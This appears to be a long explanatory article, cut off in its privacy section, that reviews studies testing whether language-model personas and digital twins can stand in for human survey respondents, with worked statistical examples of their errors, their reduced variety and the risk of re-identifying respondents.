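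Pew has an interest in the outcome, since it surveys real people and holds that speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion. It is not opposed to AI in general, and Deane writes that it is exploring what AI might add to its toolkit. It also had a better standard of comparison than most, because it recruits its panel by random selection. The experiment is strong evidence against replacing a careful national poll with digital twins of the kind Pew built. Another profile or a later model might do better, but because the results varied between models, a company selling digital twins should have to show that its product does.

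### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The survey company Verasight has published tests of simulated samples since 2025. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it would lose business if simulated ones worked well. Its reports are still useful because they give detailed figures, including some that favour the simulations.

For its first study, Verasight took 1,500 of its human respondents and wrote a paragraph about each from their demographic traits and party identity. It then asked models how each person would answer. Two of the questions, on whether people approve of Trump and which party they would vote for in Congress, were common in American polls. A third, about housing and zoning, was new.

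In results quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the human shares on the two standard questions by 4 to 23 percentage points. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", though about 3 percent of people did. The average error for the main demographic groups was around 8 points, and the error on disapproval of Trump among Black respondents reached 15 points.

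Sampling error probably does not explain the figure for Black respondents. If they made up 12 percent of the sample, there would have been 180 of them, and a 15-point miss is about twice the margin of error for a group that size. The largest errors are harder to interpret. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports that errors in the first study averaged 10 points across subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest ones. If one of those groups had only 20 members, chance alone could account for much of a 30-point gap.

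In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns tried to improve accuracy by using a better model, GPT-5, letting it reason before answering, and adding each person's voting record and an attitude question to the personas. None of these changes reliably improved accuracy, and the extra data sometimes reduced it. The estimate for one immigration question was off by 11.3 points.

Verasight later built more elaborate personas for *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* On familiar questions, the personas' totals came within about 2 points of the human totals, which is as close as two human surveys could be expected to be. On newer questions, the error rose to as much as 12.8 points. Errors within party groups ran from 10 to 14 points, compared with 6.6 overall, which again shows errors cancelling out in the total.

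Simulated samples do better on familiar questions partly because the answers are in the model's training data. Pollsters have asked about presidential approval for decades, and newspapers print the result every week. A model trained on articles that put approval at about 40 percent can reproduce that figure without simulating any respondents, but anyone can also look it up. Clients commission polls on questions nobody has asked yet, such as the reaction to a new zoning rule, and errors in Verasight's tests were largest on questions of that kind.

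In December 2025, Verasight also invited pollsters and market researchers to submit their own survey questions. It put these to 2,000 US adults and had a model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that the simulated answers failed to match the human pattern on both political and non-political questions. Almost no simulated respondents chose some of the options that real people chose. Because outsiders wrote the questions, it is harder to accuse Verasight of picking ones that models answer poorly.

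All of these tests compare simulated people with real ones. Finding out whether the personas contribute anything requires comparing the same model with and without them. Taday Morocho and colleagues did this in their World Values Survey test of February 2026 and found no clear overall gain from demographic personas. Their result concerns individual answers, whose errors might still partly cancel in a national total. Even so, it means that a good match can't be credited to the personas unless the model has also been run without them.

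### A test on an election that had not happened

Past elections are a weak test for the same reason as familiar poll questions. Verasight describes a 2024 journal article that reported a correlation above 0.9 between a simulation of the 2020 presidential race and the real results across states, but the model's training text included many articles about that race. Correlation is also unaffected by errors that are the same everywhere, so a simulation that put the Democrats 10 points too high in every state would still have a correlation of 1.

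Verasight therefore forecast 14 competitive US Senate races in 2026 and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published two weeks after the vote, describes the method. The company started with a table of 21 million types of people, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. It drew 1,000 personas per state and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate each persona's probability of voting for each party. It then compared the forecasts with preliminary returns and with polling averages from the same day.

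It scored both by the root-mean-square error of the margin between the two main parties. This is the square root of the average squared error across races, so large misses count for more.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average error towards Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

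An error in the margin is about twice the error in a candidate's share. If the true result is 52 to 48 and a forecast gives 48 to 52, each share is off by 4 points but the margin is off by 8. The simulation's typical error of 8.3 points in the margin is therefore roughly 4 points on each candidate's share, close to the best model's error in Verasight's first study.

The average lean, which was 5.7 points for the simulation and 3.8 for the polls, explains part of the simulation's larger error. The square of the total error equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of what remains. Removing the lean leaves an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. The simulation would therefore have come within a point of the polls if someone had corrected for both leans, but nobody knew them in advance.

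The lean toward Republicans is surprising, because Li and colleagues found that simulated electorates moved left as models invented more details for the personas. In the Senate test, though, most of the information about the personas came from data. Verasight had also fitted its electorate to 2024, a good year for Republicans, which may have shifted the forecasts toward them. Simulated voters do not seem to have a fixed political bias that a researcher could subtract.

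Compared with the CNN Voter Poll, Verasight's simulated voters got the direction of most demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79. They understated the size of those divides, whereas Pew found that simulated samples exaggerated them. One possible reason is that Verasight read a probability from each persona. If a model gives a typical Republican persona an 80 percent chance of voting Republican, when 95 percent of such people do, the parties will look less divided than they are. Using only the most likely answer from each persona has the opposite effect. The two organisations also asked about different things, and votes follow party lines more closely than opinions on most issues do.

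The largest errors came among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Argyle and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3 was also weaker at simulating independents, whose profiles lack the most useful clue to how someone votes, a party affiliation.

Fourteen races are too few to say much about the exact size of the gap, especially since errors in different states tend to go in the same direction in a given year, so the races are not independent tests. The polls also predicted only one more winner correctly, and they were averages of many surveys; a single poll would usually have done worse. But elections should suit the method well. The simulation used a real election result and Pew's human surveys for the make-up of its electorate, and it was still less accurate than the polls.

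### How settings change the result

A researcher has to choose a model, a temperature, how much demographic detail to include and how the model should answer, and each choice can change the result. In the gun permit example, the same three personas gave an estimate of 38 or 17 percent, depending only on how researchers read their answers. Both procedures are defensible, and a researcher who knows that the real figure is 40 percent may well prefer the one that gives 38.

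This freedom is called analytic flexibility. The psychologist Jamie Cummins (2025) measured its effects in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* by producing silicon samples with 252 combinations of settings and comparing each with the same human data. The comparisons tested whether a sample ranked the participants correctly, matched the distribution of answers, and reproduced the correlations between psychological scales. The combinations varied substantially on all three measures. Those that did best on one often did badly on another, so no single setup was best.

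If researchers try many settings, they can easily find one that matches a poll well, but the match is hard to interpret. Suppose ten setups miss a known poll result by −9, −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points. Their mean absolute error is 5 points, but a researcher who reports only the best setup can report an error of 1 point. If a setup's error on this question is unrelated to its error on the next, the best setup will miss the next question by 5 points on average, like all the others. This can happen without any dishonesty. A researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt until the output "looks realistic" is also choosing the best of many attempts, but without recording the failed ones.

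Critics have the same freedom. A company that sells human surveys could choose a clumsy prompt and report that the simulation failed. Verasight's Senate forecasts are more persuasive than its earlier tests partly because it publicly documented its procedure and committed to its predictions before anyone knew the result.

Researchers can limit the problem by tuning their settings on one group of questions and reporting the error on another, and by publishing the results of every setup they tried. Even then, a company's simulated panel may change within months of being checked, even if the company changes nothing. Verasight cites an earlier academic test in which the same prompt to the same commercial chatbot gave different results over three months.

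### The case for simulated samples

Real polls also disagree with one another, which is a fair point in defence of simulated samples. Electric Twin, a company that sells synthetic audiences, compared its product with samples from several online survey platforms. The polling firm Stack Data Strategy ran the human surveys, with the same recruitment targets and weighting for each platform. Even after bots, duplicate accounts and inattentive respondents were removed, voting intention figures differed by as much as 20 points between platforms, CMOtech Asia reports. On most questions, the synthetic audience's results fell within the range of the human samples.

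Disagreement between online polls is a reason not to treat any single one as the truth, but checking whether a simulation falls within their range is a lenient test. If one platform's poll puts a party at 25 percent and another's puts it at 45, every estimate in between passes. Adding another poor human sample can widen the range but never narrow it. Falling within the range shows that the simulation is no more extreme than the worst of the surveys a client might otherwise have bought, but not which estimate is right.

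Cheap human samples may also get worse. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI bot accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day for a dollar per survey, could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in polls. The same person could make about $22 a month on Pew's own panel, which allows one account per person and sends fewer than two surveys a month on average. A market researcher might therefore pay for simulated answers from an opt-in sample while believing they came from people.

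The best results for simulated samples come from product research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Aslak and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, developed at the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The researchers used 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys on personal care products, which asked people to rate on a five-point scale how likely they were to buy a product.

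Models that have to pick a number on such a scale tend to choose one near the middle. Maier and colleagues instead had the model, in the role of a consumer, write a sentence or two about whether it would buy the product. They used a second program to turn that text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and to measure its similarity to a reference statement for each point on the scale. They then converted the similarities into probabilities. For example, if a reply has similarities of 0.60, 0.64, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.66 to the five statements, subtracting the lowest value leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0, 13, 31, 38 and 19 percent, so the reply counts mostly as a 3 or a 4, with less weight on 2 and 5.

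The method reached about 90 percent of human retest reliability, which is how well a second human survey would agree with the first about which products people like more. If two human surveys had a correlation of 0.8, the method's correlation with a human survey would be about 0.72. A company could do quite well using such a ranking to choose which of 57 toothpastes to develop.

A simulation could rank products correctly and still get the totals wrong, for example by overrating every product by the same amount. Maier and colleagues therefore also checked the distributions of ratings. They compared cumulative shares, such as the share of people giving a rating of 3 or less, and reported a similarity above 0.85, which means the largest gap was under 15 percentage points. That is realistic enough to be useful, but a 15-point gap would be far too large for election polling. The surveys also all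 concern one kind of product, which people discuss at length in online reviews. Researchers can also adjust the wording of the reference statements, so a company with other products would need to test the method on its own past surveys.

Simulations also seem to predict the results of experiments well. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical participants in 70 US experiments that had involved almost 120,000 real people, as the economist Bickley explains in a commentary on their study in *Nature*. The model estimated how people would respond to the messages in each experiment, and its predictions correlated strongly with the real results. Bickley still warns that synthetic respondents cannot directly replace real people.

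Bias in a simulated sample matters less in experiments than in polls because experiments measure a difference between groups. Suppose that 40 percent of people support a vaccination programme after reading a neutral text and 46 percent do after reading a persuasive one. A model that estimates 55 and 61 percent overstates support by 15 points in both groups. Because the error is the same in each, it cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other, and the estimated effect of the message is still the correct 6 points.

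Piloting is the most defensible use of simulated samples. A team with twenty draft messages and money to test three can use a model to choose the three, then measure their effects on real people. If the model ranks the drafts badly, the team may miss a good message, but the human test will keep it from publishing a false finding. Simulated respondents can also show that a question is ambiguous, or that its answer options leave out an obvious reply, before anyone pays for interviews. Greenwood (2026) gives campaign professionals similar advice in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, accepting that synthetic respondents may make some useful predictions but insisting that they differ fundamentally from people.

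Subgroup errors matter even when a simulation is used only as a pilot. If it misrepresents how Republicans or Black adults would react, a team may discard the message that would have worked best with that group before testing it on people. Adding a few randomly chosen messages to the human test would show how often the simulation leads the team to discard good ones.

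## How well a persona matches the person and the variety of people

A simulated sample can match the total for every question and still contain the wrong mix of people. Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether their city should build more housing and whether schools should ban phones. Half say yes to each question, and the two answers are unrelated. In the simulated sample, half also say yes to each question, but the same 50 people say yes to both.

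| Answers | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 25 | 50 |
| Yes to housing only | 25 | 0 |
| Yes to the phone ban only | 25 | 0 |
| No to both | 25 | 50 |

Half of the real people gave one yes and one no, but the simulation contains nobody like them. Comparing only the totals would not reveal this error. The simulation also gets individuals wrong. Even if every simulated answer about housing matches the real person's, the answer about phones matches for only 50 of the 100 people, which is no better than chance.

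How well personas match individual people and the variety among them matters to a company that sells digital twins of particular people, and to anyone who uses simulated people to study which opinions go together or which people hold unusual ones. Someone who only wants to know how many people support a policy such as a phone ban can ignore these questions.

### Twins built from interviews

The most favourable evidence for digital twins comes from an experiment with 1,052 US adults, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI system interviewed each participant by voice for about two hours, following a fixed script about their lives and views on society and adding its own follow-up questions. The researchers then put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt and had the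 model answer 150 GSS questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, once after the interview and again two weeks later.

The second round showed how consistent people are. On average, participants repeated 79.5 percent of their answers, so it would be unreasonable to expect a twin to match all of them. Researchers allow for this by calculating a normalised accuracy:

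normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right / share of answers the person repeats.

The first version of the paper by Park and colleagues put this at 85 percent for twins built from interviews. A later version gave 83 percent, the figure cited in *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026). The latest version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and its main text gives the two shares separately. Dividing one by the other gives 87 percent.

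| Source of the answers | Right answers | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already achieves a normalised accuracy of 75 percent. The last column is a better guide than normalised accuracy because it shows how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency each method closes. A twin built from an interview closes half of the gap, and a demographic persona closes almost none of it.

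Normalised accuracy can exceed 100 percent. Someone who says yes to a question 80 percent of the time will, if asked twice, give the same answer both times in 68 percent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always says yes matches her 80 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 118 percent (0.8 / 0.68).

The interviews helped mainly by providing information about the person rather than capturing their way of speaking. When the team replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. When they deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy was 67.1 percent. They had removed 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions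 being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The interviews did not help predict behaviour that involved money. Participants played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins built from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic personas and 0.28 for predicting the sample's average choice. The twins were more likely than people to make the choice that earned them the most. People's interview answers may be a poor guide to how generous they are with money.

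Three members of the team later co-founded Simile, the start-up that sells twins for market research. They collected the data before founding it, but the transcripts remain private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the interview twins.

### Twins in new situations

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. The team ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation, and measured 164 preregistered outcomes. The 1,784 participants had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The team put all of those answers into GPT-4.1's prompt and compared each twin's new answers with the person's.

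They scored each answer by its distance from the human one:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The team also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, which shows whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers.

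| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about a person therefore improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a prompt with no information about them. The answers improved the correlation more, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. Squaring it gives 0.04, so a twin's answers account for about 4 percent of the variation between people on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues compare the correlation with the one between height and intelligence.

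Correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy, because twins may rank people in the right order but get the level of their answers wrong. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins put both at 3, an average error of one point. Full twins might put them at 3 and 5, which gets the order right but leaves the average error the same.

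Part of the problem is the data. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on the same background information plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question being predicted. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 questions cover a great deal of psychology, but the answers evidently do little to help predict, for example, whether someone will share a particular article. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. The highest correlation from any language model setup was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0.

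### Why the two results differ

A normalised accuracy of 87 percent is compatible with a correlation of 0.20 because the two measure different things. If 90 percent of people support a policy, twins that all support it match 90 percent of people but don't identify the opponents.

Correlations also depend on how researchers calculate them. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 1.5, 4 and 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and one participant answers 2, 4 and 6. If a model gives everyone the average answers, its answers will correlate perfectly with hers across the three questions. But they can't correlate with people's answers to any single question, because the model answers it the same way for everyone. Peng and colleagues point out that they calculated correlations across people, while Park and colleagues calculated their much higher ones across questions. Calculating across questions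 probably explains why demographic personas in the latest version of Park and colleagues' study reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality traits, even though their errors were as large as those from giving everyone the average score.

The questions also differ. The GSS mostly covers settled attitudes and facts about people's lives, which the two-hour interview also covers. Peng and colleagues put people in situations that their earlier answers did not address. In economic games, where the two studies' material is most alike, Park and colleagues also found no benefit from richer profiles.

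Two studies disagree about whether a detailed twin is more like its person or a generic model. Peng and colleagues found that full twins were closer to a model with no personal information (average distance 0.175) than to their humans (0.252). Park and colleagues found the opposite on GSS questions, where twins built from interviews and surveys matched the person's answer 73 percent of the time and the generic model's 64 percent of the time.

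### Too little variety

Suchecki and Florès suggest why totals can be accurate when individual answers are wrong. A model tends to give the answer typical of a profile, whereas real people with that profile disagree. Across 15 attitude questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for each profile but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.55 and 0.26.

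Profiles explained only 19.2 percent of the variation in individuals' answers, and the rest depends on things the profiles do not contain. No method could therefore have predicted individuals very well from their profiles. The highest possible correlation was the square root of 0.192, or about 0.44, so a model that scores 0.28 has reached more than half of the maximum.

The variance of a set of answers, which measures how spread out they are, has two parts:

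total variance = variance between profiles + average variance within profiles.

The part between profiles comes from differences in their average answers. The part within profiles comes from people who look alike on paper and answer differently. Suchecki and Florès give the first part and its share of the total, from which one can work out the second. With the total human variance set at 100, the figures are roughly these:

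| | Between profiles | Within profiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 27 | 89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 17 | 64 |

Most of Gemini's variation is between profiles, while most human variation is within them. This fits the exaggerated group differences that Pew found in its synthetic surveys. A researcher who checked only the overall spread would see little wrong, because Gemini's total variation is close to the human total.

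*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, by Bisbee and colleagues, reported an early version of the problem in 2024. According to Harry and Feng's summary, synthetic answers varied much less than real ones, and many regression coefficients, which describe how one variable changes with another, differed significantly from those in human data. Richer profiles did not eliminate the problem. In Peng and colleagues' study, twins varied less than their human counterparts on 154 of 164 outcomes.

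Giving the model more information about each person reduces the loss of variety. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of answers from demographic personas was 70 percent of the human figure, and adding interviews and surveys raised it to 87 percent. The older GPT-4o lost little variety even with demographic personas, so the loss also depends on the model.

Repeating a prompt restores little of the missing variety. A model that assigns a high probability to the typical answer will mostly give that answer again. When Suchecki and Florès repeated the same prompts, the model's answers varied only 12 percent as much between runs as answers vary between people with the same profile.

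Too little variety in personas' answers also distorts experimental results. Researchers usually express the effect of a treatment as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the answers are half as spread out as they should be, d doubles even when the difference is correct. Park and colleagues compared simulated and human effects in five published experiments. The median simulated effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic personas and 4.9 times too large with personas built from interviews and surveys, though only part of this came from the reduced spread. The sample an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who planned a study around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

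### The Turkish test

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) used the records of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. A model chose one of several reactions to a scenario, once for each of 40 personas. It also estimated, in a single reply, the distribution of reactions in the whole population. On average across four scenarios, the most popular option got 69 percent of the personas' choices, compared with 36 percent in the estimated distribution.

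No human had answered those scenarios, so the comparison shows only that the two methods disagree. In a second test, on a past national election, Özkan withheld the respondents' party preference and had the model predict their votes from their values. The largest party had won 42.6 percent, but 88.0 percent of the personas voted for it. The distribution the model stated was almost right, but probably because it had memorised the result.

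Özkan attributes the collapse to the survey's failure to record what divides these voters. Supporters of two very different parties gave similar answers about their values, and the model had no other information to distinguish them. This could happen in any country where votes depend on loyalty to a group or a leader. Özkan did not run the same test on a Western electorate, so his results show that the collapse occurs in Turkey but not whether it is worse there than in the West.

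On survey questions, asking for a distribution instead of individual choices brought three models closer to the human totals, but their answers went from varying too little to varying too much. The standard deviation rose from 40–56 percent of the human figure to 126–137 percent.

### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

In the housing and phones example, the spread of answers to each question was exactly right, but the relationship between the answers to the two questions was wrong. Barrie and Cerina looked for this error in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (2026). They gave 28 models demographic personas and compared the models' answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 GSS.

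One of their measures was the share of variation that lies along the first principal component, the single dimension that best summarises a set of answers. For two questions whose correlation is r, this share is (1 + r)/2. It is 50 percent for the real people in the example, whose two answers are unrelated, and 100 percent for the simulated people, whose two answers are identical. In a survey about politics, the first component often resembles a left-right scale, and a higher share means that a person's place on that scale predicts more of their opinions.

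The simulated answers fitted a single dimension substantially better than the human ones and lacked the smaller patterns that cut across it. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the demographic traits in the personas, the correlations between opinions weakened far more for the models than for the humans, so much of the extra correlation in the simulated answers comes from the persona profile. A model given the label "conservative" may produce fifty conservative opinions from it, even though a real conservative holds some views that do not fit.

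Other measurements also show that simulated answers vary in fewer independent ways than people's. In Park and colleagues' study, the first component accounted for 14 percent of the variation among humans and 43 percent among demographic personas. Using interviews and surveys lowered the figure to 24 percent, which closed 64 percent of the gap but still left the twins too consistent. Suchecki and Florès estimate that answers to 15 attitude questions vary along almost ten independent dimensions for people and about five for the two models they tested.

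A model that comes closer to a group's answers on individual questions does not necessarily come closer to the correlations between those answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tried to make the small model phi-3 answer like ten groups, including Germans, women and liberals, either by giving it a persona prompt or by training it further on Reddit posts from each group. The trained models came closer to the human answers on 193 World Values Survey questions taken one at a time. The persona prompts came slightly closer to the correlations between the questions, but neither method matched them.

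Williams and colleagues calculated their correlations from the average answers of the ten groups, so they tested whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another. This doesn't directly measure how opinions combine within a person, and ten groups is a small sample for estimating a correlation. Even so, their finding is a good reason to check totals and correlations separately.

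### Common people and rare people

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* gives the most detailed account of which people a persona can represent. The team used a panel of Dutch households surveyed year after year. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and had three models predict the same people's later answers. The personas contained 34 background variables, either alone or with a summary of the person's earlier answers. Some also used retrieval, in which a program searched the person's history for the answers most relevant to each new question and added them to the prompt.

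On questions from the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of people's answers with no information about them, 50.7 percent with background variables, and 53.1 percent with the summary with retrieval. Richer personas improved the match to the population's distribution of answers much more than they improved predictions for individuals. The distance between the simulated and human distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, fell from 0.530 to 0.375 and then to 0.306.

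The team also sorted the real respondents and the simulated ones separately into clusters with similar answers. They compared the two groupings with a score that is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for a perfect match. Eleven of the twelve combinations of model and persona scored close to 0, and the best scored 0.133. A company that used such personas to divide its customers into types would probably get types that do not exist among its real customers.

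Personas were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and for respondents with common patterns of answers, and least accurate for people with rare patterns. Accuracy hardly differed by age, gender or household type, so the usual check for fairness between demographic groups would have missed this failure. A simulation can be equally accurate for every age group while leaving out the people in each group who have rare opinions.

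Accuracy scores favor models that leave out people with unusual answers. Suppose that 95 percent of people with a certain profile answer A and 5 percent answer B. A model that always predicts A is right 95 percent of the time, but nobody in its simulated population answers B. A model that predicts B for a random 5 percent is right only 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Its population has the right number of people who answer B, although most of them are the wrong people.

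Losing rare people matters most when the simulation is meant to study them. A poll on school phones changes little if 2 percent of its respondents disappear, but a study of why some parents refuse every vaccine, or of a dangerous disposition that few people have, would be missing the people it is about.

If a simulation links traits too strongly, it can produce too many extreme people. Suppose three unrelated traits each occur in 10 percent of the population. In a group of 10,000, 10 people have all three. If the simulation always gives the three traits to the same people, 1,000 have all three. Researchers therefore have to check how often combinations of traits occur, as well as how often each trait does.

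### The same person in different situations

All of these tests compare people with one another, but each person's behavior also varies by situation. Someone who is careful in a meeting may be relaxed at dinner with friends. Harry and Feng argue that a fixed persona, any description that stays the same in every situation, cannot reproduce how a particular person changes.

One example is a city that tests the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. A persona described as distrusting authorities may ignore every version of the warning, while one without that trait may obey every version. In either case, the city would be relying on the model's prediction, which may not match what real residents do.

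Harry and Feng write the behaviour of person p in situation c at time t as

Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε.

Here τ is what stays the same about the person, X is the situation, and ε is random noise. I is the identity that the situation brings out, such as parent, employee or neighbour, along with ideas about how such a person should act. The variance of behaviour then splits into three parts:

Var(Y) = Var[E(Y | τ)] + E[Var(f | τ)] + Var(ε).

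The first is how much people's average behaviour differs, the second is how much each person changes between situations, and the third is noise.

A fixed persona can reproduce some of the second part, because a model reacts to the situation it reads about. Harry and Feng's claim concerns something narrower. Suppose that two residents, Rosa and Ben, rate how likely they are to leave on a scale from 1 to 7:

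| | Text from the city | Neighbour knocks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

To isolate Rosa's particular reaction to the text, subt
ract her own average and the text's average from her answer, then add the overall average: 2 − 4 − 3 + 4 = −1. Her answer is one point lower than her general willingness and the text's general effect would suggest. The neighbour's figure is +1.

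Part of this may be typical of people like her. If people who distrust authorities usually show −0.6 for the text and +0.6 for the neighbour, the remaining −0.4 and +0.4 are Rosa's own. Harry and Feng call this remainder Δ. They prove that a fixed persona's reactions have no correlation with Δ if two main assumptions hold:

- The persona contains no information about Δ beyond the person's type and demographics.
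- The situations in which researchers observe the person contain no such information either.

The proof also requires the persona and the situation to be independent of each other given the person's type, demographics and Δ. A fixed persona's reaction depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise. If none of these contains information about Δ, no calculation based on them can produce that information, however large the model is.

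This shows that even a better model could not work out Rosa's personal reactions from her age, job and general distrust of authority. It does not show that fixed personas ignore situations, or that they cannot reproduce the reactions typical of a type of person. It also does not apply to a persona that contains the missing information. If Rosa says in an interview that she deletes the city's messages but always listens to her neighbour, the transcript describes her particular reaction even though it is fixed. Harry and Feng accept that the first assumption is weaker for interviews than for lists of demographic facts, which fits poorly with their claim that no amount of detail in a persona can help.

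They also give a limit for cases where the assumptions hold only roughly:

|covariance| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

where M is the largest size that the reactions can have, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much information about Δ leaks through the persona and the situation. But two quantities no larger than M can never have a covariance above M². The limit reaches that value once the total leak is 0.125 in natural units of information, or 0.18 bits. The answer to an evenly split yes-or-no question contains 1 bit, so even a small leak is enough to make the limit say nothing. For detailed interviews, the proof therefore has little force.

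Harry and Feng propose to store a set of possible identities and let a program choose one for each situation before the model answers. This could make a simulation more realistic, but their own reasoning seems to apply to their proposal too. The program chooses based on the situation and stored facts about the person, so if those facts contain nothing about Δ, the chosen identity can't either. A simulation needs evidence of how the same person behaved in several situations, however it stores that evidence.

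Harry and Feng's experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave mixed results. In one, they simulated the personality traits visible in posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts each from different forums. Stable differences between people made up about 1 percent of the variation in the real posts. This share is low partly because a single post is a noisy measure of personality. The share was 91 percent with fixed personas and 29 percent with their method. Their method's share was almost exactly right for extraversion but still far too high for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. None of the methods captured what was particular to a person. The correlation with Δ was 0.026 for fixed personas and 0.004 for their method, and the test could not reliably detect correlations below about 0.04.

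The other experiment used a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States, who had each seen one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. An advertisement about managing blood pressure did worse among people with high or low trust in the healthcare system than among people with moderate trust. The new method matched the direction of only two of the six effects that made up this pattern, while guessing would have matched three on average. It did correctly make distrustful people less interested in every advertisement. Fixed personas matched five of the six effects, but none after Harry and Feng added one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme.

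When the team switched a persona from one identity to another, its ratings changed strongly and in the expected direction, so the model could act out an identity once it had one. The difficulty was choosing the right identity for each person and situation. Harry and Feng had written the identities and the rules for choosing them by hand. They treated trust as a single scale from low to high, which makes it hard to have people at both ends react alike. They suggest learning the rules from records of the same people in many situations, but most surveys cover each respondent in only one setting.

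## Privacy and consent of the people surveyed

The more a persona contains about a respondent, the easier it is to identify her, even without a name or address. Researchers call this re-identification. It matters because people tell interviewers things they may have told nobody else, for example about their health, drug use or sex lives, and most of them did so before anyone was building personas.

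### How ordinary facts identify a person

Facts that thousands of people share can identify someone when they occur together. Suppose a record gives a person's state, age, sex, education, race and marital status, with 50 states, 70 ages, 2 sexes, 5 levels of education, 6 racial groups and 5 marital statuses. The number of possible combinations is

50 × 70 × 2 × 5 × 6 × 5 = 1,050,000.

The United States has about 270 million adults, so the average combination of traits describes about 257 of them. Adding one of 500 occupations to the record raises the number of combinations to 525 million, almost two for every adult. People are not evenly distributed across these combinations. Hundreds of 40-year-old married white women teach in Texas primary schools, while a widowed 24-year-old beekeeper in Vermont is probably the only one. In a 2019 article in *Nature Communications*, Rocher, Hendrickx and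 de Montjoye estimated that 15 demographic characteristics would be enough to re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans.

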